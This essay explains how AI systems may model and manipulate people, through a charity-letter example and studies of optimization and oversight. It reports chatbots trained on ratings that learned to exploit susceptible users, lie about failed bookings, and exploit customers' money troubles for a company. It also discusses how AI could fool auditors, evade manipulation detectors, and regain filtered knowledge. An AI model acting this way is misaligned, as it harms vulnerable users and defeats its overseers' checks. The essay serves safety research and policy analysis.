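Some people think an AI system would have to watch enormous numbers of people to discover how to exploit human minds. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, a speculative forum post, argues that any species would barely begin to find the weaknesses in its own minds until it recorded thousands or millions of its members for hours a day. The post says social media has made this possible for humans.

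The laboratory results contradict the strong version of this claim. Dezfouli's three models were built from data on 484, 770 and 232 people, and the first *Overcooked* agent learned from 25 recordings. These agents found methods of influencing people without having watched anyone use those methods.

But the recordings came from the same tasks in which the agents later met people. A model of how people invest in a trust game gives no evidence about whether a guilt letter would work on the woman. These experiments suggest that an agent can find weaknesses with a modest amount of closely relevant data, but they don't show whether it could do so with data from some other part of life.

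An agent can also find some weaknesses without new data. Swindlers already knew how to win someone's trust with small repayments before taking the money. One commenter on the forum post argued that an AI wouldn't need to discover anything new, because demagogues and cult leaders have long used techniques that work on large numbers of people. A language model can read about these techniques.

Mass observation would be most useful for finding small effects. To measure an effect a tenth as large with the same relative precision, an experiment needs about a hundred times as many people. A platform with millions of users could therefore detect influences far too weak to find in these studies of a few hundred people. It could also look for influences that affect only an unusual kind of person.

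The forum post goes further, suggesting that tiny differences in how people scroll past different topics could become "webs of correlations mapping the human mind". Such correlations might help a platform predict someone's interests, but like the charity's records of who gives, they wouldn't show how to change what that person does.

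## What goes wrong when an agent acts on its inferences

An agent that models people more accurately misjudges them less often and so sends fewer bad letters. But it can also exploit people more easily, for example by sending a letter that appeals to guilt to exactly those who can't resist it.

### The best-looking letter out of a hundred

Suppose the agent drafts 100 letters and predicts how much each would raise the share of strangers who give, compared with the charity's usual letter. The true effects follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The predictions are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The agent sends the letter with the highest prediction.

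The predictions vary more than the true effects because they include the errors. Their standard deviation is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 points. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning letter has a predicted gain of about

2.51 × 2.24 ≈ 5.6 points

Only a fifth of the variance in the predictions comes from real differences between the letters, so on average the winning letter gains a fifth of what the agent predicted, or about 1.1 points. The other 4.5 predicted points are error. The letter ranked first partly because it was good and partly because the agent overestimated it.

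Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They showed that the option with the best predicted result tends to do worse than predicted, even if the predictions are unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't need bell curves. Let A be the letter the agent picks and B the letter that is really the best. Then

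predicted(A) − true(A) ≥ predicted(A) − true(B) ≥ predicted(B) − true(B)

The first step holds because no letter is really better than B, and the second because no letter has a higher prediction than A. The last expression is the error for one fixed letter, which averages zero, so the agent's disappointment with A must average zero or more.

The disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler give an example with three options and prediction errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are one unit apart, the best option gets the highest prediction 73 percent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation error that had put this last figure at 0.22 in the original paper.

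Writing more letters widens the gap between the predicted and real gains. With 1,000 drafts instead of 100, the highest prediction rises from 5.6 to 7.2 points, but the real gain rises only from 1.1 to about 1.4. A language model can easily write a thousand drafts, so an agent could keep finding letters with higher predictions while the charity hardly benefits.

### Correcting the estimate without improving the model

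Smith and Winkler recommend combining each prediction with a prior before choosing. In this example, that means shrinking the predictions as the agent did with test scores, using a weight of 0.2. This lowers the winning letter's predicted gain from 5.6 to 1.1 points, and the charity's actual gain no longer falls short of the prediction on average.

But the agent still sends the same letter, because multiplying every prediction by 0.2 doesn't change their order. The best of the 100 letters would gain about 2.5 points, while the one the agent sends gains 1.1, with or without shrinkage. The agent needs more accurate predictions to choose a better letter. If the prediction errors had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, the letter it chose would gain about 1.8 points.

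Shrinkage can change the choice when some predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar kind of letter has a predicted gain of 3 points with a typical error of 1, and an unusual letter has a predicted gain of 5 points with a typical error of 2. After shrinkage, the predicted gain is 1.5 points for the familiar letter and 1 point for the unusual one, so the familiar letter becomes the better choice. In a discussion of the forum post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader made this point but thought the correction usually leaves the choice unchanged.

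Other readers objected that the correction depends on the prior and on knowing how large the errors are. If the agent thinks its typical error is 1 point when it is really 2, it will shrink the predictions by only half. It will expect a gain of 2.8 points and still get 1.1. The charity can check the agent's error estimate by comparing earlier predictions with the mailings' results, though the errors may be larger for letters unlike any it has sent.

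### When a letter does serious harm

In the example so far, choosing the top letter still helps on average, but it may not if the model fails to detect a serious harm. Suppose 20 percent of strangers give after the usual letter, but one of the 100 drafts is so offensive that nobody who reads it gives. If the model ranks this draft like any other, the agent will pick it one time in a hundred, and the average gain will fall from 1.1 points to 0.9.

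However, the offensive letter may look unusually good to the agent if the donors it simulates are too polite to take offence. If the agent picks that letter one time in ten, the charity loses an average of 1 point by choosing letters this way and would do better to keep sending the usual one.

Shrinkage doesn't help, because it treats the offensive letter's high score as an ordinary overestimate and leaves the letter in first place. A more cautious rule is to choose at random from the ten letters with the highest predicted scores. When none of the letters is offensive, this lowers the average gain from 1.1 points to about 0.8. But if the offensive letter always ranked first, the rule would cut the average loss from 20 points to about 1.3.

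Trying the top letters on a few people would be better still. Sending the offensive letter to 30 strangers would probably be enough to expose the problem, because a letter as good as the usual one has only about a 1 in 800 chance of bringing no gifts from 30 people. This wouldn't catch every kind of harm. The guilt letter might bring in plenty of gifts but leave many donors feeling bad about themselves, and a model that predicts only donations would miss this even if all its predictions were right.

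### Who bears the errors

A letter can also raise giving on average while lowering it in a small group. Suppose a story about a blind villager raises giving by 6 points among 95 percent of strangers. The other 5 percent have impaired vision and find the story patronising, and their giving falls by 10 points. The average gain is still 5.2 points, so an agent that looks only at the average will send the letter to everyone.

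A trial might not reveal the problem. If the charity sent the new letter to 500 strangers and the usual letter to another 500, each group would include only about 25 people with impaired vision. The measured effect on them would typically be off by 11 points, compared with 2.6 points for everyone else.

An agent that lacks data about some people might simulate their answers, but the simulations can be least accurate for those same people. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with 3,200 people in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They asked members of each group to answer questions for themselves, and asked outsiders to answer as they imagined a member would. They then told four language models to answer as a member of each group, and checked whether the models' answers were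 closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

One question was what it is like to have a given identity in America today. Six measures of similarity for each of the four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. When the models answered as a person with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of the border.

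Wang and colleagues think this happens because online text rarely identifies its author's group, and text that mentions a group may well have been written by an outsider. They didn't find this pattern when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, because the identities made little difference to the answers.

As in other simulations, the models' answers varied less than real people's on nearly every measure. In 100 attempts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five answer categories. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while the real participants differed in which pronouns they used and described more complicated experiences.

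Using names in the prompt that are common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, often produced answers closer to those of Black participants than using the label "Black man" did. Making the models choose words more randomly made their answers more varied, but GPT-4 began writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

The researchers ran these models in 2023. They expect newer ones to have the same problems as long as they learn mainly by predicting online text, but the study can't confirm this. They also tested opinions and descriptions, not reactions to persuasive messages. Still, the results are a reason for the charity to check its simulations separately for small groups, and to ask some members of those groups about the letter before sending it.

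### Learning to single out susceptible users

An agent that models people accurately can still harm them if its goal is harmful or its reward encourages harmful behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn good ratings from users. Their main experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe.

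In one setting, other language models played users who told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking and violence, and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards its replies in the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from those in the worst-rated sixteenth. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid notice.

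The researchers then made most of the users reward good advice. The rest were susceptible, meaning that they could approve of harmful replies, and their profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with the others.

The chatbot could pick out susceptible users even when nothing it read described them as gullible. In another version, half of the users were susceptible and the only sign of it was their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit the ones who liked red. In a third, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others, so some users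 it had no reason to exploit got harmful advice by mistake.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but the chatbot therapist stayed almost as harmful even when these made up as much as 75 percent of it. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which often reduced the harm but sometimes changed its form. When a booking tool always failed, a chatbot trained without the filter learned to say that the booking had succeeded, while one trained with it learned to talk people out of booking.

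Standard tests didn't reveal the targeting. The chatbot trained with a user pool that was 2 percent susceptible scored the same as the original model on benchmarks for flattery and toxic language. A test that includes no susceptible users can't detect behaviour that appears only with them. At that rate, even a random sample of 100 real conversations would have a 13 percent chance of including no susceptible users.

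All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm. The results therefore show what this kind of training can produce, but not how common that outcome is. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on most people behaving like the susceptible users, since a small minority was enough to produce the effect.

### Evidence from later studies

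Real users sometimes reward conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that people rated potentially disempowering ones favourably, at least in the short term. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated better replies. The finding suggests that training on such ratings could encourage harm, but it doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to target people this way.

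How much a model can tell about people may affect whether it singles them out. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users decide who was at fault. The original model sided with 34 percent of the people at fault. Each 10-percentage-point increase in approval-seeking users in training raised that share by 3 to 4 points.

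The model had become more lenient with everyone because it couldn't tell what each user wanted. When users' goals were visible during training, it learned to be lenient selectively. It sided with at least 96 percent of the people who said they wanted approval, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with other users who were at fault. Hiding the users' goals therefore spread the harm over more people rather than removing it.

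Models can also exploit people without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models act as a company's chat assistant. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to promote the other. They also varied one sentence in the customer's message, which said, for example, either "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or that money was no problem.

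Across 619,600 replies, 14 of the 15 models promoted the company's option, and 12 exploited customers' distress or money troubles to promote it. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and the assistant recommended the voucher because money was tight. Among the nine openly available models, mentioning distress made this exploitation 6.7 points more common than in matching messages without that mention, and mentioning money troubles made it 10.4 points more common.

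The models were, however, slightly less likely to exploit customers who said they didn't understand the subject than those who said they did. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most 2.1 percent of its replies, so a capable model doesn't have to behave this way.

The customers' messages were also scripted, so the experiment measured what the models wrote, not whether it worked. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Sabour and colleagues that gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective and tested them on real people. The odds that people chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful.

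### Why an uncertain agent may experiment on people

An agent that doesn't know who is susceptible can try to find out. In decision theory, the "value of information" is how much better the agent can expect to do if it learns something before it chooses.

For the charity's strangers, the right letter brings a gift 26 percent of the time and the wrong one 18 percent. If the agent has a probability p of picking the right letter, perfect knowledge of which kind of stranger it is writing to would add

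26 − [26p + 18(1 − p)] = 8(1 − p) percentage points

The agent is 63 percent sure about the woman who asked about the wells, so perfect knowledge would raise her chance of giving by about 2.9 percentage points. If it were already 95 percent sure, the gain would be only 0.4 points. The less the agent knows about her, the more it can gain by testing her. It might send her a friendly message with two links to see which one she opens, and she may never realise that the message was a test.

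Testing can be worthwhile even if the agent expects the test to go badly. Suppose the agent thinks the guilt letter has a 10 percent chance of raising giving by 10 points and a 90 percent chance of lowering it by 5. On average, the letter would lower giving by 3.5 points, so the agent has no reason to send it to everyone.

But the charity has 100,000 strangers on its list, and the agent can try the letter on 1,000 of them first. It expects to lose 35 gifts by doing this. If the letter works, sending it to the other 99,000 people will bring in 9,900 more gifts, so a 10 percent chance of success is worth 990 gifts. With 1,000 people in the trial, the agent could easily distinguish a gain of 10 percentage points from a loss of 5. Under these assumptions, the trial's expected gain exceeds its expected loss for any list of more than about 4,500 people.

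The agent sends the guilt letter to 1,000 people because it doesn't know the letter will fail.

The charity needs to experiment to find out which letters work and to catch the offensive one. But the value of information depends on the agent's goal, so an agent whose only goal is to raise donations has as much reason to test for people's weaknesses as for their interests. Williams's chatbot could recognise susceptible users from their replies, but the experiment didn't show whether it had learned to draw out the replies it needed to identify them.

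### Asking the person

The charity could ask the woman what she wants to receive and whether it may use her email to choose her letters. The agent might also learn from her answer which kinds of influence she would object to, something it can't learn by watching how she reacts.

But asking an agent to be direct doesn't help much if its training rewards it for ignoring the request. In Zhang's test, some people asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong. When these people were at fault, the model sided with them 11 percentage points more often after training with approval-seeking users than before. When people at fault made no such request, the increase was 13 points, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

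People's answers can also be used against them, as happened to the airline customer. An agent can partly remedy this by stating its assumptions about people so that they can correct them. *Social Priors* (2026) cites research in which models flattered people largely because of unspoken assumptions about them, most often that they wanted approval. The researchers could get a model to state these assumptions. However, someone who does want approval might be happy to confirm that assumption.

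### Holding back when uncertain

Another option is for the agent to tailor its letters only when it is sure enough. Suppose a tailored letter gains G if the agent has judged the reader correctly and loses L if it hasn't. Sending it is worthwhile only if the probability of having judged the reader correctly is greater than

L / (G + L)

If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a success does good, the agent must be more than 90 percent sure before acting on its inference. It is only 63 percent sure about the woman, so it should send her the usual letter.

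This rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate, and language models can be very confident about someone's personality after reading too little text. The rule would also be least helpful to the people the agent understands worst, who may belong to the groups that Wang and colleagues found models misrepresent.

The standard answer may not be safe for everyone either. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) examined financial and health advice from language models. The advice scored 5 out of 7 for safety when evaluated without information about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell to 3 once the evaluation took their circumstances into account. Someone with a gambling problem, for instance, may need different financial advice from most people, and an adviser has to know about the problem to give that advice.

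A rule that an agent must hold back when uncertain also doesn't stop one that is confident and has a harmful goal. An agent that may act once it is 90 percent sure has a reason to keep testing people until it is, so the rule would have to cover the tests as well as the letters.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act restricts some of this. Article 5 has banned certain AI practices since 2 February 2025. The first two bans cover manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, they are meant to protect people's ability to make their own decisions.

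Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that it didn't intend the distortion.

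Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour and risk significant harm. Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists exceptions for common and lawful business practices and for legitimate medical or psychological treatment.

The harm requirement probably excludes much of what the charity's agent might do. A letter that guilts someone into giving $50 they didn't want to give is unlikely to count as significant harm, even if the agent sends it to a million people. A system that persuaded lonely pensioners to give away their savings would be a much clearer case of significant harm. The chatbot that encouraged a gambler to steal might also qualify. Its developers had asked only for good ratings, so a court would have to decide whether its techniques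 were purposefully manipulative.

The list of vulnerabilities leaves gaps too. Jiang's assistants exploited both money troubles and ordinary anxiety about a decision. Money troubles could count as an economic situation, but the anxiety may not fit any of the categories. A favourite colour, which isn't a vulnerability, was enough for Williams's chatbot to identify the people it could exploit.

Enforcement is also difficult because an outside auditor may see the conversation but not the company's instructions. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to recognise replies that exploited a customer's situation, which were right 79 percent of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50 percent. Language models without this training averaged at most 62 percent.

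It was harder to tell whether the company was responsible. When an assistant had instructions to hide its goal, a program trained only on openly stated goals could barely distinguish the company's influence from the model's own preferences. The program scored 53, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84, but a company could still use a style the auditors hadn't seen. Some researchers also argue that an AI system's output is harder to audit when the system models humans.

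## Keeping detailed models of people out of AI systems

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for building some AI systems that know as little as possible about people. One of their reasons was that an auditor usually has to judge a system's output by how it looks, and a system that models people may know how to make bad output look good. They were thinking mainly of future systems with general abilities like ours. Most safety research tries to make such systems infer people's wishes from their choices, statements or approval, and Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more work on systems that don't do this.

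### Designs that look good

In their example, engineers want an AI system to design public transport for a new city. They first run it on data from imaginary cities. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and statistics. The engineers have to decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant think engineers should trust an AI system's transport design more if the system doesn't model people. If the system knows a lot about transport and nothing about the engineers, the easiest way for it to make a design look good is to make it good. If it also knows what engineers approve of, it can make a bad design look good by writing a persuasive report.

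Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of each system's designs are good, and that 90 percent of good designs look good to the engineers. Of the bad designs, 10 percent look good if the system doesn't model people, and 60 percent do if it does. Without human models, the chance that a good-looking design is good is

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90 percent

With human models it is

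(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 60 percent

If the system could make bad designs look good as often as good designs do, the figure would be 50 percent, and the engineers would learn nothing from the inspection.

However, knowing about people should also help the system design better transport, because people will use it. In this example, a system with human models would have to produce good designs about 86 percent of the time, instead of 50, for its good-looking designs to be as trustworthy as those from the system without human models. It may be able to do that, but the engineers would struggle to confirm it, because the system can fool the inspection they would use.

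Leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem completely. When the engineers reject a design, they revise the system and try again, and eventually a bad design may get through. If ten versions produce bad designs, and each has a 10 percent chance of passing, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one passes. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less dangerous because the engineers test only one design per revision, while a system that can predict their reactions can test thousands of designs on its own model of them.

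The charity has the same problem if its director must approve every letter. An agent that can predict the director's reaction can look for a letter that makes donors feel guilty but doesn't seem manipulative to the director.

### Bugs and simulated minds

Models of people may also make mistakes in a system's design more harmful. If a programmer reverses a sign so that the system pursues the opposite of its goal, a system meant to solve puzzles would fail to solve them, but one with an accurate description of what people value might work towards whatever they most want to avoid. Someone could also exploit a system whose goals include people's wellbeing by threatening to hurt them unless it cooperates.

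A good psychological model would help a faulty system hide what it is doing by letting it predict its overseers' mistakes. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a small change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. The chatbot therapist in the experiments by Williams and colleagues fits this description, since training on user ratings was enough to make it exploit susceptible users.

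But a system can also do harm because it knows too little about people. The robot that only followed its instructions broke Alice's vase, while the one that had inferred what she wanted walked around it. Keeping models of people out of AI systems might therefore make catastrophes less likely but ordinary accidents more common.

Another reason to keep detailed models of people out of AI systems is that a very detailed simulation of a suffering person might itself suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated minds "mind crime". The charity's table of how often strangers give can't suffer, but nobody knows how detailed a simulated donor would have to be to suffer from reading the guilt letter, or whether a computation can have feelings at all.

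The other argument is that people pursue goals, so a system searching for a program that predicts them well may end up running a program with goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises this risk only slightly.

### An AI that understands machines but not minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky's stricter version of the idea, described in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, lets an AI model any mind, including its own, only in ways its makers have approved in advance. Bostrom uses "genie" to mean an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and behaviourism was a school of psychology that avoided explaining behaviour by inner states.

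Such an AI could still become extremely good at understanding physical objects and technology. The hope is that this would be enough to achieve something that changes humanity's prospects, while the AI would be less able to manipulate its programmers, simulate people who can suffer, or redesign itself.

To keep detailed models of people out of an AI system, its makers would need a set of human models too simple to be conscious or to support manipulation. They would also need to detect every attempt by the system to model a person in some other way, including indirectly. An AI that studies traffic, for instance, is also studying drivers. Arbital suggests either building a system that itself recognises when a problem involves modelling people and switches to an approved model, or carefully limiting what the system can do and having people approve each new subject before the system thinks about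 it.

The second option could take a lot of work. If the AI asked to model a new aspect of human life once per second, it would make 86,400 requests a day. At one minute per request, checking them all would take 180 people working eight hours a day.

It may also be hard to find models that are useful but too simple to be used for manipulation. The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained could steer people's choices using small models of how people behave in a single task. Even with only a table of how many people give after each letter, the charity's agent would send the guilt letter if that letter raised the most money, without needing to know what guilt is.

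One commenter on the Arbital article doubts that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine an AI that is safe until it starts thinking about people, and believes such an AI would already have something badly wrong with it. The second objection seems right for an AI that is actively looking for ways to escape control, but it is less convincing for one whose minor faults become dangerous when combined with a good model of its users.

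### What an AI loses by knowing less about people

Kumar and Garrabrant accept that an AI without human models would be hard to use well. It might prove theorems or design machines that build things atom by atom, but someone would still have to work out how to use these abilities to improve the world. People would have to specify each task exactly, and they tend to leave out things they care about.

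Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the robot that spared Alice's vase, made a stronger version of this objection. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, so picking out the behaviour people want takes many bits of information. An instruction such as "change as little as possible" supplies only a few. Shah argues that the most useful AI systems will be those that gather and correctly interpret the most information about what people want, and that a system with that much information can model people.

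Developers who leave out human models would therefore fall behind those who don't. Shah thinks the approach makes sense only if the whole world agrees to it or one developer is so far ahead that it can give up some of its lead. Even then, that developer would probably need help to stop others from building dangerous systems, and its AI couldn't predict how society would react to its actions.

By the time of a conversation with Shah about this, published in 2021, Garrabrant had come to think that the best reason for avoiding human models was that it would make an AI's reasoning easier to monitor. Overseers might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but it would be much harder to tell whether an AI that is thinking about people is planning to manipulate them. For instance, the charity's agent might predict that a letter will make the woman feel guilty, and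 could use this either to avoid the letter or to choose it.

Shah's main worry was that the approach would also rule out some kinds of oversight. If people grade an AI only on its results, such as whether a bridge stands up in a simulation, the AI learns little about them. If they also grade its reasoning, it learns what they find convincing. But if nobody grades its reasoning, it may get good results by methods nobody would approve of. Shah agreed that for a physics system, grading the reasoning would greatly increase how much the AI learned about people. For sales or marketing it would make almost no difference, because the task requires knowledge of people.

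Shah thought an AI limited to science might be the safer choice if it was only somewhat more intelligent than people, but much more frightening if it was far more intelligent. Such an AI might seek more resources, start studying the people who control them, and learn quickly. It would then have models of humans without having been taught to do what people want. Garrabrant agreed that people shouldn't rely on the approach forever. As a deliberately silly example of how they might move on, he suggested that the AI could invent a way to scan brains, so that a computer could run many copies of a trusted person to work on the remaining problems.

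Shah guessed that relying on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Garrabrant wasn't confident that either approach was safer, but thought the risks were different enough that researchers should explore both. Much of their disagreement was about how well people will be able to see what an AI is thinking. If overseers can reliably recognise manipulation, there is less reason to give up the benefits of human models. Shah still agreed that it would be good to steer AI towards subjects like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Doing so would rule out the charity's agent.

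### Three ways to prevent manipulation

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, compared three ways to stop an AI from manipulating people. Developers could disable the AI's ability to manipulate, keep it from learning that there are people to manipulate, or make it not want to manipulate them.

Developers might build an AI out of separate parts and switch off the part that handles manipulation. Byrnes objects that a generally capable AI must be able to learn skills its makers never gave it, such as how to repair a machine that nobody has invented yet. It could learn to manipulate people in the same way, and it would have a reason to, because influencing people helps with almost any goal, including raising money for wells.

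This argument applies to systems that keep learning and have access to information about people. A system that has finished training and has no such access can't easily rebuild the skill. But such a system would be less useful, and a long conversation with a user might give it enough information to start rebuilding it.

Kumar and Garrabrant recommend the second route, but they admit that it is hard to keep all information about people from leaking in, which Byrnes also points out. A transport plan has to specify seat heights and rush hours, and even an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. An AI can infer preferences from such traces, as the algorithm did from Alice's room, but they don't necessarily reveal enough to manipulate anyone. An AI could learn about people's leg length and working hours from a transport plan, but little about whether a letter appealing to guilt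 would work on them.

Byrnes thinks the third route is the most promising, though perhaps not very promising. Developers would train a detector that responds when the AI is manipulating someone or thinking about doing so. The detector would make the thought unpleasant for the AI, meaning that the AI would drop it and think about something else. Byrnes believes researchers can build a detector that mostly works, but thinks one that always works may be impossible. The AI must also not want to sabotage the detector.

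A detector that catches most manipulative plans may not be good enough for an AI that considers many plans. If the detector misses 1 percent of manipulative plans and the AI considers 100 independent ones, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. The AI may then choose that plan because no remaining plan works as well. The developers would also need examples of manipulation to train the detector, so they would have to decide cases that philosophers disagree about, such as the guilt letter.

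### Filtering out a technical subject

The leading AI systems of 2026 learned from huge amounts of human writing, so the second route is no longer open to them in its original form. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on text and video made by people. Developers could still remove some of the text about people before training the next system. Recent experiments have tested this kind of filtering on technical subjects.

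O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning facts about biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their strongest filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

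The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the forbidden knowledge, but did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on another 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models whose makers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Attackers can usually undo that kind of suppression within a few hundred training steps, whereas the filtered models still had less of the knowledge after 10,000.

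Larger models seem to lose more from filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual tokens, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Removing tokens slightly reduced the model's knowledge of the closely related field of biology but had no noticeable effect on its knowledge of more distant subjects.

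These results show that developers can leave a specific gap in a model's knowledge, though the gap may not be permanent. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations on viral proteins, though the true figure could be from 13 to 60 percent. On other proteins, they improved 99 percent as much. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost abilities, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model.

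Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* models would also cost less than $100 if the attacker has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think finding this text may be the main obstacle. The text they used in their attacks came from a project that spent over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous information would be harder to collect.

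### Why knowledge of people is harder to filter

None of these three studies involved removing knowledge of how people react to one another, and there are reasons to expect that filtering it out would work less well. Facts about dangerous viruses come from a small share of documents, while almost everything people write contains some evidence about people. For example, a recipe might mention that the writer's mother-in-law would be hurt if she left out the raisins. A filter for text about psychology or persuasion would miss this, but a model could learn something about guilt from it.

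Suppose the training text is 500 billion tokens, about the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in the main stage. If a technical subject makes up 0.1 percent of the text, a filter that catches 99 percent of that material leaves 5 million tokens. If half of the text contains evidence about how people behave, an equally good filter leaves 2.5 billion tokens, about eight times as many as the researchers used in their attacks. That filter would also delete about half of the training data, including much of what the model needs to understand instructions.

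Models can learn a subject from very small remnants of it in their training data. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from English documents that contained an occasional French phrase.

Models can also use related knowledge to infer some of what was filtered out. In the protein experiments, filtering harmed predictions of a mutated viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well the virus would function, perhaps because the models could learn more about stability from other proteins. Similarly, an AI that had never read about fundraising might use what it had read about neighbours who borrow tools to predict how donors react.

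O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. Other researchers had found that removing abusive text from training data sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behaviour. Knowledge of people includes both kinds. The result of a particular fundraising experiment is a precise fact, and a filter could probably remove it. The expectation that someone will feel bad after breaking a promise is more like a tendency, which a model can form from millions of ordinary sentences.

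Even where filtering works, a user can supply the missing information. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about dangerous biology well when researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambled the model's processing of such passages, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a helpful passage. The charity's agent gets information about a donor whenever it reads the donor's email, and it could look up a fundraising handbook.

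Someone who wanted to restore a model's knowledge of people by further training could also easily find suitable text, because forums and published letters are full of it. They therefore wouldn't face the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hope will stop most attackers.

### Restrictions that are still possible

Some AI systems hardly need models of people and can do valuable scientific work without being able to predict how their users will react. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models without using any written text, and these models could help scientists predict the effects of mutations. Shah and Garrabrant discussed another example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These systems are much narrower than the behaviorist genie, and somebody else has to decide what to do with their predictions.

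A developer of general systems could still exclude particular kinds of data, such as profiles of named people or records of which messages changed whose mind. This data is specific and relatively easy to identify, so it is closer to the technical subjects on which filtering has worked. Excluding it might make it harder for a system to pick out vulnerable people. It probably wouldn't make the system much less persuasive in general, because the models in the large political experiment were about 95 percent as persuasive without personal information as with it.

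The audit argument also suggests a remedy that doesn't require keeping the AI ignorant of people. The engineers could add a test that doesn't depend on how a design looks to them, such as a simulation of passengers' journeys. Suppose good designs pass this test 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent, however good they look. If the system models people, a design that looks good and passes the test has a 93 percent chance of being good, compared with 60 percent without the test.

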